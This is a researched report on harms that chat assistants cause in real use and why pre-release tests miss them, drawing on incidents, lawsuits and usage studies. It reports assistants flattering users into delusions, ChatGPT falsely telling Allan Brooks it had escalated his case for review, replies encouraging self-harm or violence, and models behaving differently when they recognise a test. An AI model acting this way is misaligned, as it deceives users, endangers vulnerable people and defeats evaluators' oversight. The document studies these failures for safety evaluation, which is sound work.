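# Harms that appear only when an AI system is in use, and how testing before release can anticipate them

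## Why a harm can be absent from tests and present in use

Companies that build chat assistants test each new model before release. These tests are called pre-release evaluations, and most consist of prompts and scored replies. Some harms still reach users of models that passed, because those harms depend on things the tests left out: who the user is, what the conversation has already covered, what the system has stored about the user, and what the user does after reading the reply. These and any connected tools make up the deployment context, meaning everything around a model's reply in real use.

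Suppose two people ask an assistant whether they should pay off their credit cards with a single loan secured on their home. The assistant gives both the same reply, telling them that the loan will cut their interest payments and how to apply. One of them has a steady salary and saves money. The other is about to lose most of her shifts at work, misses the payments and loses the house. A reviewer who saw only the reply could not tell which outcome would follow. Similarly, dieting tips may suit a healthy adult and endanger someone recovering from an eating disorder. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, use the term "user welfare safety" for how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. Their grader (a person or, more often, a language model that scores replies against written criteria) rated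 identical replies as less safe when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

### How context enters a reply, and what tests put in its place

A language model continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. In a chat assistant, that text usually begins with instructions from the company that runs the product, followed by notes from earlier sessions if memory is switched on. The rest consists of the conversation so far (including the model's own replies), anything connected tools have returned, and the newest message. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different replies.

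A change in any of these parts can change the reply, even if it is unrelated to what the user asked for. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests with the user's apparent identity, and replied more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. A mistaken assumption stored in memory during one session can also affect the advice given in a later one.

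A static benchmark replaces all this with fixed prompts and a fixed way of scoring the replies. Typically each prompt is a single message with no history or memory behind it, and nobody acts on the answer. This makes the test easy to run and repeat, and lets developers compare models. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke failures, is more flexible and can run for many turns. OpenAI, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), lists both targeted evaluations and red teaming among its checks before release. But a red teamer usually plays an attacker, while the woman with the failing income trusts the assistant and asks it an ordinary question.

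Benchmark prompts differ measurably from ordinary questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely cited suites of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. The suites may still serve their purpose, since their designers meant to imitate attackers and real attacks may look much more like the benchmark prompts. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this.

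### Three layers of evaluation

The case for testing more than the model came from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries once assessed a plant by assessing each part separately and adding up the results. This works poorly where software and people interact freely, because some of the danger comes from the interaction. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to generative AI and proposed three layers of evaluation, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and on whether the product labels machine-written text. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on society, such as whether trust in shared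 media falls, which depends partly on institutions like fact-checkers.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023, and most were at the capability layer. That count is now three years old, and long studies of people using AI have since become an active field. But according to *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have led that work, while the language-processing community that builds and tests the models has mostly stayed out of it.

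Ibrahim and colleagues shifted the focus from layers to the design of the test. They call an evaluation static if it judges isolated inputs and outputs, and interactive if it follows how a conversation develops with a responsive user or measures how using the system affects people over time. A test can be interactive without human participants if a program plays a realistic, adaptive user, while a test in which volunteers grade single replies is still static. They identify two kinds of harm that a single-turn test will always miss. Harm is compositional when each reply is benign but the repetition does damage, and emergent when the troubling behaviour starts only after several turns.

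### A sum for separating the faults

These criticisms overlap, and a simple sum helps to pull them apart:

> Expected harm = the sum, over all contexts, of (how common the context is) × (how often the model misbehaves in it) × (how often that misbehaviour hurts the person)

The sum only counts injuries, so if some are worse than others, each term needs a weight for severity. Researchers who study persuasion call the last two factors propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model attempts a harmful behaviour, and efficacy is how often the attempt changes what a person believes or does. The first two factors together give the behaviour's prevalence, which is how often it occurs in real use, for example per 100,000 replies.

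All the numbers in the table are invented. They describe a million conversations about debt, in which misbehaviour means recommending the secured loan without asking about income.

| Context | Conversations | Rate of bad advice | Chance that bad advice hurts the person | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure income, opening question | 950,000 | 2% | 0.1% | 19 |
| Insecure income, opening question | 40,000 | 2% | 5% | 40 |
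| Insecure income, long conversation in which the model has already praised the plan | 10,000 | 30% | 10% | 300 |

Suppose the developer tests the model on 500 opening questions and it gives bad advice on about ten of them, or 2%. That is close to the true rate of 2.28% across the million conversations. But the score gives almost no information about harm, because the suite has no long conversations, which make up 1% of use and account for 300 of the 359 people hurt. More generally, Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not limit the failure rate on another, unless the tester has a separate reason to link the two.

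Now suppose red teamers discover the long conversations, and the developer makes them half of the suite. The suite no longer omits these conversations, but it overrepresents them, so the failure rate rises to 16%, seven times the true figure. This suite is useful for finding failures and checking whether a repair worked, but it can't be used to estimate how often users will meet the problem.

Both suites count bad replies but don't measure how people react to them. In the invented million, people with secure incomes receive bad advice 19,000 times and 19 of them come to harm, while the long conversations contain 3,000 cases of bad advice and 300 people are hurt. A developer trying to reduce the number of bad replies would therefore start with the secure-income group, even though the long conversations harm more people. Grading the text more carefully would not help much because, as Ibrahim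 and colleagues point out, testers have to measure the person to establish whether manipulative wording changed their decision. Once experiments have linked a model behaviour to a human outcome, they say, testers can go back to counting the behaviour as a cheaper stand-in for that outcome.

The remaining fault is in the middle factor. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If the model picks up cues that a long conversation is scripted, and gives bad advice in 3% of such tests instead of 30%, the estimate for the table's last row drops from 300 people to 30. The suite that is half long conversations would then show an overall failure rate of 2.5%, close to the true 2.28%, but only because two large errors cancel. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) names narrow coverage,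 unrepresentative prompts and evaluation awareness as the central limits of existing tests at OpenAI and elsewhere. In that study, a detector model identified nearly all the conventional tests as tests. The paper does not list the missing human reaction as a limit, and its own method does not measure that reaction because it grades the model's replies.

Other testing methods cover different factors. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the human side of a conversation, often from a synthetic persona, which is an invented description of someone's age, circumstances and aims. Testers can use simulated users to cover long conversations and varied people, but the simulated reactions are only guesses at what a person would do. In a field test, recruited people use the system for ordinary purposes while researchers measure what happens, so the test covers the last factor directly.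 Replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, takes past users' conversations, cuts them at a user message and has an unreleased model write the next reply, so contexts appear in roughly the same proportions as in real use. A company can also learn from release itself. In a staged rollout, it releases the model to successively larger groups and can stop between stages. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. These live tests include all the factors, but any harm affects real users.

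### Harms with no bad reply in them

The sum treats the contexts as fixed, but the assistant's own earlier replies helped create the long conversation in the last row. A new model can therefore change how common such conversations are as well as how it behaves in them. A more serious problem is that when no single reply counts as misbehaviour, the total is zero however badly the person fares, because the middle factor is zero in every row.

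*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, however, the assistant keeps validating the same account, learns which explanations the user accepts, and makes alternatives harder to consider. The paper uses the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when their tests focus on isolated outputs or dramatic incidents. A test with several turns can still miss such harms if the grader labels only the final answer.

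Mitchell and colleagues draw the same contrast using the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. A single mention is ambiguous, but a reviewer can learn much more from a trend across sessions. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) goes further and argues that single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms differ in kind, because timescale affects what counts as a harm and whether the person can notice it.

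*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces developers' failure to catch these harms to how assistants are trained. Companies train assistants partly on human preferences. Raters compare candidate replies and choose one, and training then makes similar replies more likely. Raters judge only the replies in front of them, so the training signal doesn't reflect whether a user regrets the advice three weeks later. This training rewards sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The paper cites episodes such as OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 as a sign that the problem is not a rare accident. Tests confined to a single session have the same short horizon. They give strong evidence of how good a reply seems now, but weak evidence of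 hardened beliefs, lost confidence in one's own judgement or growing reliance on the assistant.

This argument concerns what tests can detect, and it is much weaker evidence of how often the harm occurs. Li and colleagues say that the case about mistrust is hypothetical. Anderson and colleagues cite accounts of mounting reliance and delusion, which show that such cases exist but do not give a rate. Long use is not in itself a harm, since it may be how someone learns a subject or gets through a lonely month, and a person who grows isolated while talking to an assistant may have turned to it because of the isolation. Testing for accumulating harm therefore requires naming an adverse outcome in advance and comparing people who used the system with similar people who did not, or who used a different version. The calculation still works if it counts whole courses of use instead of single replies,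 but each observation then takes weeks to collect.

### How many samples a rare failure needs

A test could miss a failure because the failure is rare, even if the test had the right contexts in the right proportions, measured the human reaction and was not recognised by the model as a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

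If a failure occurs with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing none in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a tester needs about 3/p tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 tries. Conversely, a tester who sees no failures in n tries can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

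Kaur calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites in the comparison has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
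| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures, so finding none is real evidence against them. But AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts about 19 times out of 20. These figures overstate what the suites can detect, because they assume independent prompts, and benchmark authors often write many variants of one template. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a suite's effective size is about 29% of its nominal size, so 520 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones.

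Very rare failures can be reliably detected only with unmanageably large test samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations has a 9.5% chance of containing such a failure, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. Yet if a service produces a billion replies a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would happen about a hundred times daily.

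Testing each prompt only once can also miss harms, because a model's replies to the same prompt vary at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most likely wording, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

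Seeing a failure once is also much easier than measuring its rate. To estimate a failure rate p with a standard error of about a tenth of its value, a tester needs around 100 failures. That takes about 100/p samples, or 100,000 if the rate is 1 in 1,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that two thousand runs typically produce no failures. That result puts an upper limit of about 1 in 670 on the rate, but it doesn't show whether a change to the model made the failure rarer.

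A larger sample solves only this problem. In the invented debt example, bad advice in long conversations makes up 0.3% of all conversations, so about 1,000 conversations drawn at random from real use would probably include a case. A suite of opening questions would never include one, however large the suite, because it contains no long conversations.

Drug developers have dealt with these limits for decades. They call the 3/n bound the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use, under regulatory requirements, to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. Drug regulators also keep collecting reports after approval, when the drug is taken by far more people, who are less like the trial volunteers. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare most current AI evaluation to clinical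 trials without this later monitoring. They argue that benchmarks treat variation among users as noise to remove, and that AI evaluation also needs something closer to epidemiology and post-market surveillance, which would record side effects, workarounds and longer-term outcomes among people who use the systems in everyday settings.

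## Incidents and usage records after release

Most of what the public knows about harm from chat assistants after release comes from users who came forward, journalists, lawsuits, and companies' studies of their own logs. Individual cases show how a harm developed, and usage logs give a rough idea of how often similar conversations happen.

### Bing's long sessions

Microsoft began letting people try a chat version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. Within days, testers were posting conversations in which it insulted them or insisted that the year was still 2022. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours on 14 February. The chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it. It said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

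Microsoft explained the next day that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or drift from its intended tone. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. The company also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for general conversation and entertainment. On 17 February it limited each session to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. It said most people found their answer within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft loosened the limits within a week.

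The cap made the risky context less common but did not change how the model behaved in it. It also cut off harmless long conversations. Microsoft's figures suggest why ordinary testing could miss the problem, since a set of 200 typical conversations would have contained about two with 50 or more messages.

### A million words with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, had no psychiatric history, according to case summaries by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. The episode lasted nearly a month in May 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update.

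Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain over a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he describes how ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on him, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. It also urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

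When Brooks finally recognised the delusion, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was escalating the matter and, some hours later, that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

Adler then ran automatic classifiers on a sample of 200 messages from the transcript. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published the classifiers in March 2025 to detect emotional patterns in chats. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, a TechCrunch report on the analysis, it is unclear whether OpenAI was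 running such classifiers on live conversations at the time.

So tools that could detect the pattern already existed when the conversation took place. It is less certain that they would have made a usable alarm, because Adler ran them on a conversation he already knew had gone badly. Friendly, harmless chats also contain a lot of agreement and praise, and a test on one bad case can't show how many of these chats the classifiers would flag.

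Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, the team sent a general message about factual errors and suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down. He wrote again, attaching excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had read them. No test of the model would have revealed this failure. It also makes the evidence of harm less complete, because a company that mishandles such reports will undercount them.

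A case series covered by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) found that some people started with practical, everyday tasks, grew to trust the assistant, moved on to personal or philosophical questions, and developed a consuming fixation.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's admission about long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In the complaint, they allege that Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it over several months. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the company never intervened. They argue that OpenAI could have cut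 the conversations off, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

An assistant can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous reply later in the same conversation. OpenAI described this pattern on the day the family sued, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages over a long period. A test that scored only the reply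 to the first mention would miss this fault.

The statement is strong evidence that the weakness existed, because the developer made it against its own interests. But it included no figures for how long a conversation had to be before the safeguards failed, or how often they failed. Researchers have since investigated this in controlled studies of long conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations based on real situations.

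OpenAI has also tried using summaries to carry safety information from one conversation to the next, so that a warning sign is not lost when the user opens a new chat. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI found that this improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could affect how the assistant responds to that user in later chats.

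On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health problems and pushed some users to suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Raine's parents and Brooks are among the plaintiffs listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By late July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco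 on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

A complaint contains allegations, and each side quotes the parts of a transcript that help its case. Lawsuits can still produce evidence that researchers cannot get otherwise, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal records. The San Francisco cases are being coordinated partly so that they can share this process.

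### Who reads the troubling chats

OpenAI was slow to learn how common such conversations were, partly because its investigators were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In early 2025 they were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

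By August 2025, OpenAI had a process for users who appeared to be planning to hurt others. Automated systems sent their conversations to a small team, which could ban accounts and alert the police to imminent threats of serious physical harm. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of the conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to review millions of messages and could not keep up.

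Detecting a danger doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, families of the dead and injured filed seven lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to report it to the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it takes action, including revoking access, when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence.

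OpenAI also uses language models to look for failures in millions of conversations. These AI judges explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and estimate the effect on the user. OpenAI found that the judges caught problems users had complained about, problems suggested only by a slight change in the user's tone, and some that users did not seem to notice. The method covers far more conversations than human reviewers can read, and it doesn't depend on complaints. However, the judges infer the effect on the user from the text.

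### How often users show signs of distress

A company can't calculate prevalence from conversations that reach reviewers through a filter, because the filter selects the worrying ones. It has to sample its traffic or run a classifier over all of it. OpenAI published its first such estimates for mental health in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed guides to the signs of each problem, then estimated how many users and messages showed them. The last column below applies its weekly rates to a billion users.

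| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The suicide figures also use two different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

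The rates are so low that classifier errors can change them a great deal, as OpenAI warned. Suppose that 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,700 people, for an estimate of 0.17% instead of 0.07%. A classifier that missed half the real cases and made no false alarms would give 0.035%. OpenAI gave no margins of error and said its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

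These figures belong to the first factor in the previous section's sum, how common a context is. They do not show how often ChatGPT replied badly to these people, or whether it made anyone worse. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by 65% to 80% across these areas. But it did not publish the rate before or after the update, so readers can't work out how many bad replies remained.

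The post also reported that, in tests before release, the updated model met OpenAI's standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, against 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the 8% failure rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which also limits the precision of the scores. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

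*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, an earlier study published in March 2025, looked at emotional use more broadly. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and carried out a randomised trial lasting several weeks. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs, and very heavy users reported more dependence. The study did not produce one overall rate that could be scaled up to a billion users.

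These findings appeared two months before Brooks's long conversation. OpenAI's safety researchers proposed reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

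### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and two outside institutions looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They measured only the potential for these effects, which they call disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards.

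The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations where the harm was unlikely to arise, such as purely technical work. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the person regretting a message Claude had written or acting on a false belief. A privacy-preserving system grouped descriptions of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

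The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, such as a reply confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. At these rates, a billion conversations a day would include about 760,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs and roughly 3 million with a severely vulnerable user.

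About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of the sample, so the overall figure could understate the rate for an assistant that people use mainly for personal matters.

Claude most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, and in most groups of such conversations the distortion grew over time. In one group, users who suspected that others were watching them asked for Claude's opinion over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Claude called ordinary coincidences proof, and the users built larger conspiracy theories around each confirmation.

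Sharma and colleagues point out that the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people may never realise that they acted on a distorted belief, or may not return to say so. The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But the ratings could also overstate harm. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this counts a "severe" rating as a match when the human chose "moderate". For an outcome found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, a few such disagreements could change the figure substantially.

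A separate analysis used conversations on which people had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to become more common over the year, though this could reflect a change in who gave feedback. These conversations also received a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on such ratings to find harm would tend to miss them.

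### Inside the chats of people who reported harm

Random samples of single conversations contain few severe cases and can't show one person's use over months. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues instead collected complete logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or a family member's. Participants volunteered through a survey or through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had only 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained many of the messages.

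The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to identify them. The model labelled 15.5% of user messages as delusional, and 21.2% of chatbot messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were labelled sycophantic, a category that also included restating the user's point to signal understanding. In 37.5%, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as highly significant, for instance by telling someone that an idea could be worth billions.

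Two researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal, but for only 82 of the 133 marked violent, so an unchecked classifier can badly inflate a count. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which may be the discouragement figure reported by mistake.

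Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The logs can't show whether this is because romantic replies keep people talking or because people who are already attached write more romantic messages and also talk for longer.

These percentages also cannot be applied to a billion users, because the researchers recruited people who had been harmed and dropped logs that showed no evidence of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, although replies from GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusions. The study is valuable for showing what a realistic test would have to contain. *DelusionEval* (2026) similarly argues that test data drawn from general collections of chats does not capture the long histories and emotional dynamics found among vulnerable users.

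### Whether the chatbot made a difference

A user who shows signs of psychosis might have developed them without a chatbot. In any large population, some people are in crisis every week. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that about 5% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2023. OpenAI would therefore find many suicidal users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, or if it helped more people than it hurt. The survey figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%, because it covers a year, relies on a confidential survey, and uses a broader definition.

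None of the usage studies compared users with similar people who did not use the assistant. Case reports can come closer to showing an effect when they document a change in one person over time. Brooks had no psychiatric history, and his transcripts show how the belief grew, which makes ChatGPT's influence more plausible than a count of distressed users could. But one case can't show how many people would have reacted as he did to the same replies.

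Chat logs also end when the user stops writing, so they don't show whether that person recovered, moved to another assistant or went to hospital. Medical records can supply some of this information. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. But doctors know about a patient's chatbot use only if someone mentions it, and they seldom see the conversations.

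Companies are in the best position to connect these records, but they decide who sees them. Anthropic published the prompts it used to classify conversations, so others can examine its definitions but can't repeat the count on the original chats. Outsiders can test the finished product. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an October 2026 assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. That result casts doubt on how well OpenAI's fixes work for teenagers, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur in real use.

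Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities. They also ask for records of borderline cases, in which someone used the assistant in a worrying way but no harm followed. Researchers could then compare people who came to harm with people who had similar conversations and did not.

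## Tests that vary user information and conversation length

In usage logs, the user's circumstances, the length of the conversation and the assistant's memory all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them made a reply worse. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one at a time and keeping everything else fixed. Most of these tests involve no live users. Even when people supply chat histories or rate the replies, the tests don't measure what a person does after reading a reply.

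### What the grader knows

The simplest test keeps the AI system's reply the same and changes only what the grader sees. In December 2025, Kempermann and colleagues ran such a test, using language models to turn Reddit posts about health and money into 48 general questions with no personal details, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions.

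People with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary clients. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health and family, and the highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse. The grader, OpenAI's o3 model, scored each reply twice, once without the client's profile and once with it, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

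| Subject and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

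Replies scored without a user profile averaged about 5 (safe). The same replies averaged about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when scored for highly vulnerable users. The differences between the three models were small by comparison.

One of the profiles describes Aisha Thompson, a 17-year-old in Detroit who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends eating fewer calories than the body uses, weighing in once or twice a week and measuring the waist every two weeks. It suggests cutting another 150 to 200 calories a day if the numbers don't change after a few weeks. Only the last line advises people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional. The reply is ordinary advice for most adults, but the weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse for Aisha.

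The paper's financial example is less convincing. A single father who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The paper faults the reply for suggesting a savings account, where the money would earn far less than his debt costs him. But the reply recommended the account only while he decided, and its next step included paying off any debt with interest above about 7% or 8%.

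Users might close the gap themselves by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, the researchers asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which facts they would most likely include, and ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two groups largely agreed. The researchers then added one, three or five of these facts to each question and collected new replies. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but the grader still rated the replies about a point lower when it saw the full profile than when it didn't.

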